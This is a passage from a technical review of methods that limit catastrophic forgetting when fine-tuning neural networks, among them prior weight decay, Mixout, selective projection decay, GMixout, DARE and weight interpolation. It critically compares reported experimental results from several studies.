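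Forgetting scores are also hard to interpret without the score on the new task. A very large λ prevents forgetting, but only because it stops the model from learning. A regulariser is useful only if it preserves more than plain fine-tuning does at the same new-task score. The comparison should include plain fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer steps, which also keeps the weights near the anchor but doesn't need a second copy of the model.

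### Early tests, 2017 to 2019

The earliest tests on language tasks mostly did not measure forgetting. When Wiese and colleagues added a pull toward the earlier weights while fine-tuning on biomedical questions, the score on single-answer questions fell from 24.6% to 22.6%, and the score on questions with a list of answers fell from 23.6% to 20.4%. Both scores are for the new task, so they show that the pull did not help the network learn biomedicine, but they don't measure how much it retained about Wikipedia.

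Miceli Barone and colleagues had better results in translation. They trained models on millions of general sentence pairs, then fine-tuned them on about 200,000 pairs from TED talks. Their plain fine-tuning included early stopping, which ends the run when the score on held-out talks stops improving, so this is one of the few comparisons between pulling weights back toward the earlier model and taking fewer training steps. The table gives BLEU scores on TED talks.

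| Method | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 27.76 | 16.81 |
| Fine-tuning with early stopping | 31.20 | 18.67 |
| with the pull | 31.25 | 18.91 |
| with dropout | 31.33 | 18.80 |
| with both | 31.48 | 19.10 |

The pull alone added almost nothing for German and gave a small but statistically significant gain of 0.24 for Russian. Combined with dropout, it gave a significant gain in both languages. The main practical advantage of the pull was that training no longer had to stop at the right moment. Plain fine-tuning into German began to overfit between the second and third pass through the data, while training with the pull showed no clear overfitting. A developer with too little data to hold some back could therefore train for a fixed number of passes. But the test sentences all came from the new domain, so the scores do not measure whether the pull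 preserved the translation of other kinds of text.

Lee and colleagues tested forgetting directly in the handwriting experiment where they measured drift, though not in a language model. They expected Mixout to reduce forgetting. Their small network reached 99.2% accuracy on EMNIST digits. They then fine-tuned it on MNIST digits for five passes with either Mixout or dropout, and repeated each run ten times.

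After fine-tuning with Mixout, accuracy on EMNIST fell 27 points to about 72.3%. Lee and colleagues write that with dropout at probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, accuracy "respectively drops by 0.041, 0.074 and 0.105", and that these drops are larger than Mixout's. This can't be literally true, because drops of 4 to 11 points are much smaller than 27. According to the caption of their graph, dropout lost more than Mixout at every probability, so the three numbers are probably the losses beyond Mixout's. Dropout would then have ended at about 68%, 65% and 62%.

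Lee and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that Mixout prevents forgetting. They report that raising the mix probability kept the weights closer to their old values, but accuracy on the old task, EMNIST, ended near 72.3% whatever the probability. At a probability of zero, Mixout and dropout are both plain fine-tuning. If Mixout's results stay flat down to zero, plain fine-tuning would also have ended near 72.3%. In that case Mixout prevented no forgetting, and the gap between the two methods came entirely from the damage done by dropout. The experiment did not test prior weight decay.

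### Llama-2 fine-tuned on mathematics

In 2024, Chen and colleagues included the pull toward an earlier model as a baseline for a new method, MoFO. At each step, MoFO updates only about 15% of the weights, those with the largest values of Adam's running average of the gradient. It doesn't need a copy of the earlier model.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 39,500 mathematics problems for two passes (about 620 steps), with a peak learning rate of 0.00002. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, measures the new skill. The general score averages the results of the commonsense, MMLU and programming tests.

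| Method | GSM8K | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.7 | 43.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 49.4 | 38.3 |
| Updating a random half of the weight blocks at each step | 47.5 | 43.8 |
| LoRA | 43.3 | 43.1 |
| MoFO | 47.7 | 44.3 |

In a graph by Chen and colleagues, models trained with the pull had forgotten more than models trained with MoFO at similar GSM8K scores, and scored lower on GSM8K where the two had forgotten a similar amount. The run with the pull that scored highest on GSM8K also ended further from the original weights than MoFO did.

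Chen and colleagues seem to have tested a reasonable range of penalty strengths. They added λ‖w − u‖² to the loss and tried five values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01. A weight that always moved in the same direction could drift by about 0.006 during the run. For a weight that had drifted by 0.001, the penalty's gradient at the largest λ would be 0.00002. If the loss gradient had a total length of 1, spread evenly over 7 billion weights, it would be about 0.000012 per weight. The penalty at the largest λ could therefore be strong enough to counter the loss gradient, while at the smallest λ it would be 100 times weaker.

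Chen and colleagues use an example with two weights to explain why their method, MoFO, might do better. The anchor is (0, 0), the old task's loss is ½(w₁² + w₂²), and the new task's loss is (w₁ − 1)²(w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever either weight equals 1. The zero-loss solutions nearest the anchor are (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the old loss is 0.5. Adam moves both weights equally and ends at (1, 1), where the old loss is 1. MoFO moves only one weight and ends at one of the nearest solutions.

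With a pull of λ = 0.01, the two weights still move together but stop at (0.8, 0.8), where the old loss is 0.64 and the new loss is slightly above zero. The pull has shortened the path, but the optimiser has still missed a solution that is better for both tasks. The example shows that penalising distance does not always lead to the closest good solution, but it is built to favour MoFO, and in a real run random noise could tip the weights toward one of the nearest solutions.

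All the full fine-tuning runs on this model used the same learning rate, so there is no comparison with plain fine-tuning at a lower rate. The closest substitute is the method that updates a random half of the blocks, which gives each weight about half as many updates. It has no anchor, yet it kept the general score within 0.1 points of the original and lost only 1.9 points on GSM8K. When Chen and colleagues updated just 10% of the weights at random, the general score was 44.0 but GSM8K reached only 35.0. Much of the forgetting in plain fine-tuning may therefore have come from updating the weights more than the new task required.

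Chen and colleagues also tested elastic weight consolidation, which pulls important weights back more strongly. They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on eight tasks in sequence and measured how its scores on earlier tasks had changed by the end. With plain fine-tuning, those scores fell by an average of 10.3 points. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the fall only to 8.3 points, while MoFO reduced it to 5.4 and the two combined reduced it to 4.4. With replay, which mixes examples from the earlier tasks into training, the scores instead rose by an average of 4.7 points.

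### Stronger pulls on important weights

Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?*, also pull some weights back more strongly than others, but estimate their importance more cheaply. They first fine-tune the model with LoRA on the Pile, a large collection of general text. At each step, they multiply each weight's movement by its gradient, which gives that weight's contribution to lowering the loss. If ωᵢ is the total contribution of weight i and Δᵢ is its total movement, its importance is

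Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ)

where ξ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They then fine-tune on a specialised dataset with the penalty Σ Ωᵢ(wᵢ − uᵢ)², which they make stronger in layers with high overall importance. The anchor u is the model *after* the extra training on the Pile.

The table shows their results for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on science questions (SciQ) or medical questions (MedMCQA). Perplexity is measured on general text, and lower is better.

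| Method | SciQ perplexity | SciQ accuracy | MedMCQA perplexity | MedMCQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.94 | 95.1% | 4.94 | 18.5% |
| LoRA | 5.05 | 96.2% | 5.04 | 53.7% |
| LoRA, after training on the Pile | 5.31 | 96.1% | 5.15 | 53.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 4.88 | 96.3% | 4.79 | 56.4% |
| Song and colleagues' penalty | 4.64 | 97.1% | 4.64 | 55.8% |

The fairest comparison is between the model with the penalty and the one that had the same training on the Pile without it. The penalty lowered perplexity from 5.31 to 4.64 on SciQ and from 5.15 to 4.64 on MedMCQA, and it raised accuracy on both. Preventing forgetting cannot alone explain why perplexity fell below the original 4.94. Some of that improvement probably comes from the extra training on the Pile, which Song and colleagues also use to measure general ability.

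The results for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, are weaker. After medical training, its perplexity was 3.37 without the penalty and 3.34 with it, compared with 3.28 originally. The penalty raised medical accuracy from 33.7% to 36.1%, but ordinary LoRA without the training on the Pile reached 38.4%. Song and colleagues also tested both models on PiQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics. Every method scored between 46.9% and 51.1%, about what guessing would give, so the differences are not evidence that any method learned better.

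These experiments show that pulling important weights back can reduce forgetting, but none tested an equal pull on every weight, so we can't tell whether varying the pull by importance is necessary. When Song and colleagues removed the differences between layers, perplexity on SciQ rose only from 4.64 to 4.75, but that version still adjusted the pull on individual weights by importance. An equal pull would be much simpler because it doesn't require estimating importance, which took about 1.2 hours on one graphics processor with their method and 26 to 27 hours with elastic weight consolidation.

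Song and colleagues may also have used too high a learning rate. They trained for five passes at 0.0008, eight times the rate that Chen and colleagues used for LoRA. The penalty helped the Llama model learn the new task as well as retain the old one, which suggests that without it the weights moved too far even for learning the new task. A lower rate might have had both benefits, but Song and colleagues tested only one rate. They did vary the strength of the penalty. As they increased it, perplexity kept falling, but so did accuracy on PiQA, so they chose a strength that balanced the two.

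### Four penalties and a gentler recipe

Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested prior weight decay directly on a recent model in *When Synthetic Data Hurts*. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 embedding model with 0.6 billion weights to search 34,396 written procedures, called skills, for the ones an AI agent needs for a given task. An embedding model turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find related texts. Nearly all of the 13,271 training examples were AI-generated.

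They compared four penalties, all with LoRA. L2-init (their name for prior weight decay) and elastic weight consolidation act on the LoRA weights. L2-init pulls these weights toward their starting values. The ranking penalty limits changes in how the model ranks skills for a task, and the embedding penalty limits changes in the numbers the model assigns to each skill.

The first three score columns give the share of correct skills that appeared in the model's top ten results. The last column gives the average of the same measure over six general search datasets unrelated to skills.

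| Training | 21 real tasks | 10 real tasks | 2,414 synthetic tasks | General search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.850 | 0.534 | 0.591 |
| Aggressive, rank 16 | 0.507 | 0.650 | 0.577 | 0.550 |
| Aggressive, rank 32 | 0.498 | 0.700 | 0.566 | 0.550 |
| Gentle, L2-init | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Gentle, elastic weight consolidation | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.607 | 0.590 |
| Gentle, ranking penalty | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
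| Gentle, embedding penalty | 0.540 | 0.850 | 0.608 | 0.592 |
| Gentle, no penalty | 0.539 | 0.850 | 0.609 | not reported |

Murtaza and colleagues conclude that the penalties prevent forgetting and improve learning of the new task, but the runs with penalties also differed from the aggressive runs in other ways. The aggressive recipe used a learning rate of 0.00002 and trained LoRA matrices throughout the network. The gentle recipe used a quarter of that rate, trained matrices only in the attention layers (the parts that combine information from different words) and limited them to rank 8, which gives them fewer weights.

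The last row of the table shows the effect of the gentle recipe by itself, with the embedding penalty set to zero. Using three random seeds, Murtaza and colleagues got practically the same results as with any of the penalties. On these tasks, the gentler recipe is enough to explain why the model did not forget. The researchers also note that the LoRA rank mattered much more than the strength of the penalty.

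The results for individual tasks also suggest that the penalties hardly affected training. Compared with the original model, all four penalised models improved on the same one of the 21 real tasks and got worse on the same two. On each of these three tasks, the four models' scores changed by exactly the same amount. Penalties that work in such different ways would be unlikely to produce identical changes if they strongly affected training.

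For L2-init, the formula offers a likely reason. Murtaza and colleagues divide the sum of squared differences by the number of trainable weights:

(1/P) Σ (wᵢ − uᵢ)²

They do not report the strength by which they multiply this average. With two million trainable weights, for example, a nominal strength of 0.1 would correspond to a λ of only 0.0000001 in the usual formula, (λ/2)‖w − u‖². Unless they used a very large multiplier, the pull was negligible. Their version of elastic weight consolidation also divides by the number of trainable weights.

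With the gentle learning rate but a higher rank of 32, there was some forgetting for a penalty to prevent. The score on the ten real tasks fell from 0.850 to an average of 0.817 without the embedding penalty and 0.783 with it. With ten tasks and three seeds, that difference is probably noise, but there is no sign that the penalty helped. A more informative experiment would add L2-init to the *aggressive* recipe at several strengths and test whether it prevents the large losses there, but Murtaza and colleagues did not report one.

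### Mixout on large decoder models

Mixout has even less evidence behind it than prior weight decay. None of these three modern studies includes it, and Lee and colleagues tested forgetting on a small network that classified digits. They noted that Mixout does not depend on a model's architecture, and left tests on other pretrained language models to future work.

The dropout that many developers use with LoRA is a form of Mixout, but at its usual settings the penalty factor p/(1 − p) is less than a twentieth of its value at the settings that worked best on BERT. We therefore can't infer much from ordinary LoRA training about how Mixout would perform at those higher strengths.

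A test on a large decoder would need to separate Mixout's pull toward the old weights from its other effects. Adam takes smaller steps under Mixout, which could reduce forgetting without any such pull. Mixout also blocks the gradients of randomly chosen weights, and Chen and colleagues' runs with random updates show that a model can keep most of its general ability with that blocking alone. The test would show that mixing in the old weights matters only if Mixout preserved more general ability than either a lower learning rate or random blocking at the same score on the new task.

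## What changes when the anchor, the mask or the timing is altered?

Standard prior weight decay and Mixout pull every weight toward one fixed checkpoint, with the same setting throughout training. A single number, λ or p, must therefore be high enough to keep the weights that support old abilities near their checkpoint values, and low enough to let the weights needed for the new task change.

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, tested whether any λ can do both. They took CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, and fine-tuned it with prior weight decay on the clip-art images in DomainNet, a collection that shows 345 kinds of object in six styles. They then tested it on clip art and on four other styles.

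| λ | Drift | Accuracy on clip art | Accuracy on other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 79.9% | 41.3% |
| 0.0006 | 0.39 | 79.3% | 41.8% |
| 0.003 | 0.24 | 76.6% | 40.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7% | 37.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3% | 14.9% |

None of the eleven strengths tested raised accuracy on the other styles by more than half a point, and the strong ones stopped the model from learning. The collapse at λ = 0.1 may be partly due to the pull holding a new output layer near its random start. The model probably had such a layer, because CLIP can classify these pictures well without fine-tuning if it keeps its original way of matching them to class names.

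The printed algorithm multiplies λ by the learning rate, but the experiment probably used coupled decay or left the learning rate out. If it had followed the printed algorithm, λ = 0.1 could have cut drift by 95% only if the learning rates summed to about 200, which would take millions of steps at the rates usual for Adam.

### Selective projection decay

Tian and colleagues' remedy, selective projection decay (SPD), applies the pull to one layer at a time, and only when a condition holds. If g is the layer's gradient on the current batch, the optimiser computes

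c = −g · (w − u)

and pulls the layer back only if c is negative. This happens when moving further from the anchor would raise the loss. Take a single weight with u = 2 and w = 2.5. If g = 1, the loss rises as the weight grows, c is −0.5, and the pull applies. If g = −1, the new data favour moving further out, c is 0.5, and the optimiser leaves the weight alone.

The condition comes from treating λ as a trainable parameter. The slope of the next step's loss with respect to λ is the learning rate times a quantity of the same form as c. When this slope is negative, a stronger pull would have lowered the loss.

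The strength of the pull depends on how far the latest step carried the layer. Let d₀ be the layer's distance from the anchor before Adam's step and d₁ its distance after. The deviation ratio is

r = max(0, d₁ − d₀) / d₁

and the pull is w ← w − λr(w − u). If a step takes the layer from a distance of 1.00 to 1.05, then λ = 1 brings it back to 1.00 and λ = 2 brings it to 0.95. If the step reduced the distance, r is zero and there is no pull. Because r compares two distances, λ means the same thing at any learning rate, which avoids the confusion over conventions in ordinary prior weight decay.

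SPD therefore acts only when a step moves the weights away from the anchor even though lowering the current batch's loss would mean moving them back toward it, and in effect it cancels that outward movement. Adam's momentum can cause such a step by carrying earlier steps forward.

In the clip-art experiment, raising SPD's λ from 0 to 2.1 reduced drift from 0.59 to 0.31 and raised accuracy on the other styles from 41.3% to 45.7%, with no loss on clip art. At an equal drift of 0.34, the uniform pull gave 78.9% on clip art and 41.1% on the other styles, while SPD gave 80.7% and 45.3%, so the benefit came from which movement SPD removed.

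Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison, training on each of the six styles in turn. Averaged over the six, accuracy on unseen styles was about 31% with either plain fine-tuning or the uniform pull, and 37% with SPD. The uniform pull did help when the task was to label each pixel of a photograph, raising the overlap score from 66.0 to 73.5 on clean images and from 44.0 to 56.7 on corrupted ones. SPD reached 74.3 and 60.1.

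The SPD experiments also included LLaMA language models with 7 and 13 billion weights. These runs trained only small added components, either LoRA matrices or adapter layers, so the anchor was zero and SPD became a selective form of ordinary weight decay. The scores are average accuracies on eight sets of commonsense questions.

| Model and method | AdamW | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, adapters in series | 70.8 | 76.1 |
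| 7B, adapters in parallel | 72.3 | 76.5 |
| 7B, LoRA | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| 13B, LoRA | 80.5 | 82.2 |

Tian and colleagues took the AdamW scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them, and they chose λ separately for SPD, so some of the gain may come from tuning. All eight test sets match the training data, so the results show better learning of the new task but do not measure forgetting.

### High-rate Mixout as an average of many networks

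Lee and colleagues found that Mixout worked best on BERT at high mix probabilities. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, in *High-Rate Mixout*, later found the same for image classifiers that face unfamiliar kinds of images. The best p was 0.9 for vision transformers and 0.8 for ResNets, whose accuracy dropped sharply at 0.9. In ResNets, swapping whole convolutional kernels (the small grids of weights that detect a pattern anywhere in an image) scored 1.6 points higher than swapping single weights.

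One explanation for the benefit is that Mixout resembles an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Ensembles often do better than their members because the members make different mistakes. Under Mixout, each mask defines a different mixture of old and new weights, so one run trains many overlapping networks.

After training, the developer uses a single network. Let Φ be the mixed weights under one mask, w their average over all masks, and f the network's output. If the mixtures stay close to w, then

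f(Φ) ≈ f(w) + ∇f(w) · (Φ − w)

Φ − w averages to zero over all masks, so the last term vanishes and the average prediction is roughly f(w). One forward pass through the deployed network therefore approximates the average prediction of the whole ensemble. The error grows with the squared distance between Φ and w, and at p = 0.9 the mixtures lie about three times as far from w as w lies from the anchor, so the approximation is good only if w stays close to the anchor.

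Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' measurements show that the single network only roughly approximates an average over many mixtures. Pairs of mixtures from a small vision transformer disagreed on 28% of images in familiar styles and 43% in an unfamiliar one. Averaging the predictions of about 50 mixtures was enough to match the single network on familiar styles. On the unfamiliar style, the single network was still about one point more accurate than an average of 100 mixtures, so something besides ensembling must contribute to its accuracy there.

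The main comparison uses five image datasets, each divided into domains such as art styles or camera locations. The model trains on all domains but one, and the score is its accuracy on the one left out. The rival method averages the weights of 18 fine-tuned models.

| Dataset | ResNet, plain | ResNet, Mixout | ResNet, 18 models | Transformer, plain | Transformer, Mixout | Transformer, 18 models |
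|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.7 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| VLCS | 79.6 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| OfficeHome | 70.5 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 52.6 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| DomainNet | 48.5 | 47.7 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| Average | 67.8 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 67.1 |

Mixout's average is slightly ahead on the ResNet and behind on the transformer. Averaging the 18 models' predictions instead of their weights gave 68.8 on the ResNet and 67.0 on the transformer. The ResNet result depends heavily on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs. Without it, Mixout averages 71.8, the 18 models 72.3 and plain fine-tuning 71.6. On VLCS, Mixout did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning with both networks.

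Training 18 models takes 18 times the computation of one plain run, while Mixout would take about 0.7 times the computation of a plain run if the program skipped the gradients of replaced weights. However, the 18 models came from the search for good training settings, so a developer who runs such a search anyway can average the resulting models with little extra computation.

Prior weight decay had almost no effect in the same set-up. On OfficeHome, it changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points, whether it was added to plain fine-tuning or to Mixout.

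### GMixout: a moving anchor and a longer-lived mask

In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning*, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues argue that standard Mixout has two weaknesses. A fixed anchor holds the model back when the pretrained network is poor at the new task, and drawing a new mask at every step leaves the mixtures too similar. Their variant, GMixout, changes both the anchor and the mask schedule as described below, where ρ is the share of the old anchor kept at each update.

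1. The anchor starts as the pretrained model. The program draws a mask that releases about 10% of the weights and holds the rest at their anchor values.
2. It trains the released weights for k steps under the same mask.
3. It moves the anchor part of the way to the trained weights: new anchor = ρ × old anchor + (1 − ρ) × trained weights.
4. It resets the current weights to the new anchor, draws a new mask and returns to step 2.

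The default is ρ = 0.5, and the main DomainNet experiments used k = 100. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues describe standard Mixout as the case k = 1 and ρ = 1. Taken literally, those settings would return every weight to its pretrained value after each step, so standard Mixout must also skip the reset in step 4.

The moving anchor changes where the weight eventually settles. In the one-weight example, where the pretrained value is 2 and the new optimum is 4, Mixout with p = 0.9 settles at 2.2. GMixout cannot settle short of 4, because the anchor follows the weight as training moves it. Nothing pulls the weight back to the original model. Only the length of the run, the partial anchor updates and the small share of weights released at a time limit the drift.

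The table compares the methods on a CLIP model. For DomainNet, the model trains on one of four styles, and the score is its accuracy on the other three, averaged over the four choices of training style. For iWildCam, the model identifies the species in wildlife photographs from cameras in familiar or new places, and the score (macro-F1) weights rare and common species equally.

| Method | DomainNet | iWildCam, familiar places | iWildCam, new places |
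|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 70.1 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.5 | 46.5 | 36.4 |
| SPD | 67.1 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| Mixout | 67.3 | 43.5 | 32.9 |
| LoRA | 69.0 | 49.7 | 35.9 |
| Training a fixed random 10% of weights | 69.4 | 47.9 | 35.2 |
| Averaging five fine-tuned models | 65.0 | 46.8 | 37.6 |
| GMixout | 72.6 | 51.8 | 38.4 |

Plain fine-tuning, SPD and Mixout all left the model worse on unfamiliar DomainNet styles than it was before fine-tuning, while GMixout improved it by 2.5 points. On iWildCam, where the pretrained model was nearly useless, standard Mixout did worse than plain fine-tuning. This is what one would expect if a fixed anchor is harmful when the pretrained model is poor at the task.

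Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tested which change matters by training on sketches only. GMixout scored 75.3 on the other styles, and a version with the moving anchor but no mask scored 68.3. They conclude that masking is essential, but the version without a mask also updates ten times as many weights at each step. Training a fixed random 10% of the weights, with no swapping or moving anchor, gave a score of 72.0 on the same test, so about half of the seven-point gap may come from updating fewer weights.

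Holding the mask longer helped further, with a score of 76.2 when k was 200 or 300. The mask should still change at some point, because in *High-Rate Mixout*, keeping one mask for the whole run made training diverge at high rates and did worse than plain fine-tuning at p = 0.1.

GMixout's advantage is smaller on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. GMixout averaged 60.7 on four altered versions of it, compared with 60.5 for the fixed random 10%, 59.1 without fine-tuning and 54.4 for standard Mixout.

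The only language test used BERT-base, a smaller version of the BERT model in the stability experiments, on CivilComments, a dataset for recognising toxic online comments. The score is the accuracy for the demographic group on which the model does worst. Plain fine-tuning scored 63.6, Mixout 67.6 and GMixout 69.0. Training a fixed random 10% of the weights scored only 56.8 and LoRA 58.5, the reverse of the pattern on images, so Mixout's benefit here can't come merely from changing fewer weights. GMixout's gain over Mixout is small, and Aminbeidokhti and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

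### Anchors that follow a sequence of tasks

A developer who fine-tunes a model on several tasks in turn has to choose whether to anchor it to the original checkpoint or the latest one. The original checkpoint protects only the abilities the model started with. The latest also protects what it has learned since, but small drifts can add up over many tasks.

Recent theory covers anchors of this second kind for linear regression, where the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, studied tasks that arrive in random order. For task t, the learner minimises

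½‖Xw − y‖² + (λₜ/2)‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

where X and y are the task's inputs and answers and wₜ₋₁ are the weights after the previous task. They assumed that one set of weights solves every task exactly, and asked how fast the average loss over all tasks must fall as the number of tasks k grows.

Without a pull, the best proven guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/k^(1/4). With a fixed λ of R²(ln k − 1), where R measures the scale of the largest task's data, it shrinks as (ln k)/k. With a pull that grows from task to task,

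λₜ = (13R²/3) × (k + 1)/(k − t + 2)

it shrinks as 1/k, and no method can do better in the worst case. For 10,000 tasks, leaving out constant factors, the three guarantees are 0.1, 0.0009 and 0.0001. Over 100 tasks, the rising λ goes from about 4R² to about 219R², so the model learns freely at first and changes less and less.

Levinstein and colleagues did not show that training without a pull is this slow, so better guarantees for it may exist. They also proved that limiting the gradient steps on each task, with fewer steps on later tasks, gives the same rates as the penalty. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) studies this substitute because fully minimising the penalised loss for every task takes a lot of computation.

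Noise in the data changes the best regularisation strength, λ. In *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) allowed wrong labels and tasks whose true solutions vary around a common centre. They proved that the best fixed λ grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks T, as T/ln T. With no noise and identical solutions, the best λ shrinks to zero. Unlike Levinstein and colleagues' worst-case guarantee, this result concerns average performance on random data.

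In this setting, the pull works mainly by averaging out noise. A strong pull makes the model combine information from many tasks instead of following each new task's errors. If the tasks differ, any fixed λ eventually becomes too weak, and adding more tasks makes the model worse.

Karpel and colleagues suggest tuning λ on a short sequence and scaling it up, for example by 100 when going from 10 tasks to 1,000. The rule held roughly for a network with one hidden layer on 500 images of handwritten digits, where they flipped 20% of the labels. Every task used the same images with different label errors, so the tasks were much more alike than a series of real fine-tuning jobs would be.

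### Moving the weights back after training

A developer can also fine-tune without any regulariser and move the weights back afterward. The simplest way is interpolation, as in WiSE-FT:

w_new = u + s(w − u)

where s is between 0 and 1. Training needs no second copy of the model, and the developer can try many values of s after a single run. With prior weight decay or Mixout, each new strength means another run.

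On ImageNet, interpolation preserved more than any penalty that Tian and colleagues tested. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on four altered versions.

| Method | ImageNet | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 67.7 | 48.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.7 | 47.0 |
| Prior weight decay | 83.4 | 46.1 |
| SPD | 84.2 | 50.1 |
| Interpolation | 80.9 | 55.6 |
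| SPD, then interpolation | 81.7 | 56.5 |

Interpolation lowered the score on the new task by 2.7 points but raised it on the altered images by 8.6, well above both of the models it combines. Limiting drift during training and then reducing it by interpolation worked slightly better still, so the gains from the two steps can add up.

The results were much worse on PaliGemma, a 3-billion-weight model that answers questions about images. LoRA fine-tuning on one set of questions raised the score from 54.4 to 86.3 and also improved all nine other question sets. Interpolation lowered the score to 71.4 and reduced the other nine. Fine-tuning had done no damage on these tests, so moving back toward the pretrained weights only gave up gains. Tian and colleagues note that the method needs a pretrained model that can already attempt the task, which excludes BERT with a new, random output layer.

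### DARE: Mixout's formula applied once

DARE (drop and rescale) takes a fine-tuned model, sets a random share p of its differences from the base model to zero, and divides the rest by 1 − p. The resulting weights are u + M(w − u)/(1 − p), where u is the base model's weights, w is the fine-tuned weights, and M is the random mask. Mixout uses the same formula, but DARE applies it only once, after training has finished.

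DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), also differs in purpose, thinning out fine-tuning changes before several models are merged. After DARE removed 90% of the changes, the internal representations of each token still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the full model, where 1 means the same direction. Leaving out the rescaling usually made results worse, and the harm grew with p, the fraction of changes removed.

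DARE does not, on average, move a model back toward its anchor, because its rescaling keeps the expected weights at w. The expected squared distance from the anchor u grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 the thinned model is typically 3.2 times as far from u as the original model was. Mixout's masks produce a pull only because the optimiser adjusts the weights in response to them, whereas DARE is applied after training, when no optimiser is running.

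Without the rescaling, DARE does move the model back, much as interpolation does. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) added together the changes from four specialist models. Dropping 90% of the changes without rescaling left the combined model with only 22% of the specialists' gains and general accuracy 0.2 points above the base model's. Multiplying all the changes by 0.25 instead kept 52% of the gains and put general accuracy 1.7 points above the base model's.

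Random dropping may not be what makes DARE work. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that an edit preserves performance if its effects on the loss cancel out across the weights, where each weight's effect is its change multiplied by its gradient. Dropping changes at random is only one way to achieve this. A high drop rate p is also not always best. In *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025), DARE did better with p = 0.3 on Gemma-2-9b, a language model with 9 billion weights.

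### Choosing which weights to restore

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Mixing for MLLM Adaptation*, choose a separate mixing ratio for each weight. They treat the old and new losses as bowls centred on the old and new weights, and find the point where the combined loss is lowest. If h is a weight's curvature in the new loss, H its curvature in the old one and α the importance of the old tasks, the weight becomes

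w_new = (hw + αHu) / (h + αH)

This has the same form as the solution for elastic weight consolidation, but it is calculated at the end of training. In the earlier example, the weight has values of 2 and 4, and both losses are equally steep in it. It ends at 3.0 when α = 1 and at 3.8 when α = 0.1, which is within the range that worked best.

A second version either restores a weight fully or leaves it unchanged. Mixout picks the weights to restore at random, but this version restores those with the lowest values of ½(h − αH)(w − u)², which matter most to the old tasks and least to the new one. Restoring 10% of the trainable weights was usually enough.

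Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. The general score is the model's average score on eight other tests.

| Model | OKVQA | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.8 | 66.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 58.0 | 50.4 |
| DARE | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Curvature-guided mixing | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| Restoring selected weights | 60.2 | 65.7 |

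Restoring selected weights recovered almost all of the lost general ability and improved the new skill. DARE recovered almost none, which is consistent with its leaving the average unchanged, and in the other three experiments its general score was lower than plain fine-tuning's. Ranking weights only by the size of their change gave a combined score of 54.0 for old and new tasks, compared with 62.8 for the full method. Adding only the old task's curvature raised the score to 61.7, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which weights mattered to the old tasks.

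Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary interpolation, so it is unclear how much the separate ratios add. They also needed examples of the old tasks, though only eight per task. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses curvature to weight the pull during LoRA training. It proposes that developers publish a summary of each weight's importance along with the weights, so that others could use such methods without the original data.

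Some forgetting may be hard to undo after training. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting in language models to the output weights for tokens that rarely appear in the new data. Editing those weights after training recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost. A small change to the optimiser during training prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in all seven stable configurations, on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights.

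## Is distance in weight space the right thing to limit?

Prior weight decay and Mixout limit how far a model's weights drift, but a developer wants to preserve the model's behaviour. A small enough drift cannot change the model's outputs much, though larger drifts of equal length can have very different effects. In the one experiment in this report that compared many measures, changes in the model's outputs predicted forgetting much better than changes in its weights.

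### Why a small drift is safe

If the slope of the log-probability that a model gives to an old answer, with respect to the weights, is never steeper than G, a drift of d can change that log-probability by at most G × d. With G = 50, for example, a drift of 0.01 could change it by at most 0.5, so the probability could rise or fall by a factor of at most 1.65. If G holds for every input, so does this bound, even for abilities that nobody thought to test. The developer needs no old data to limit the drift.

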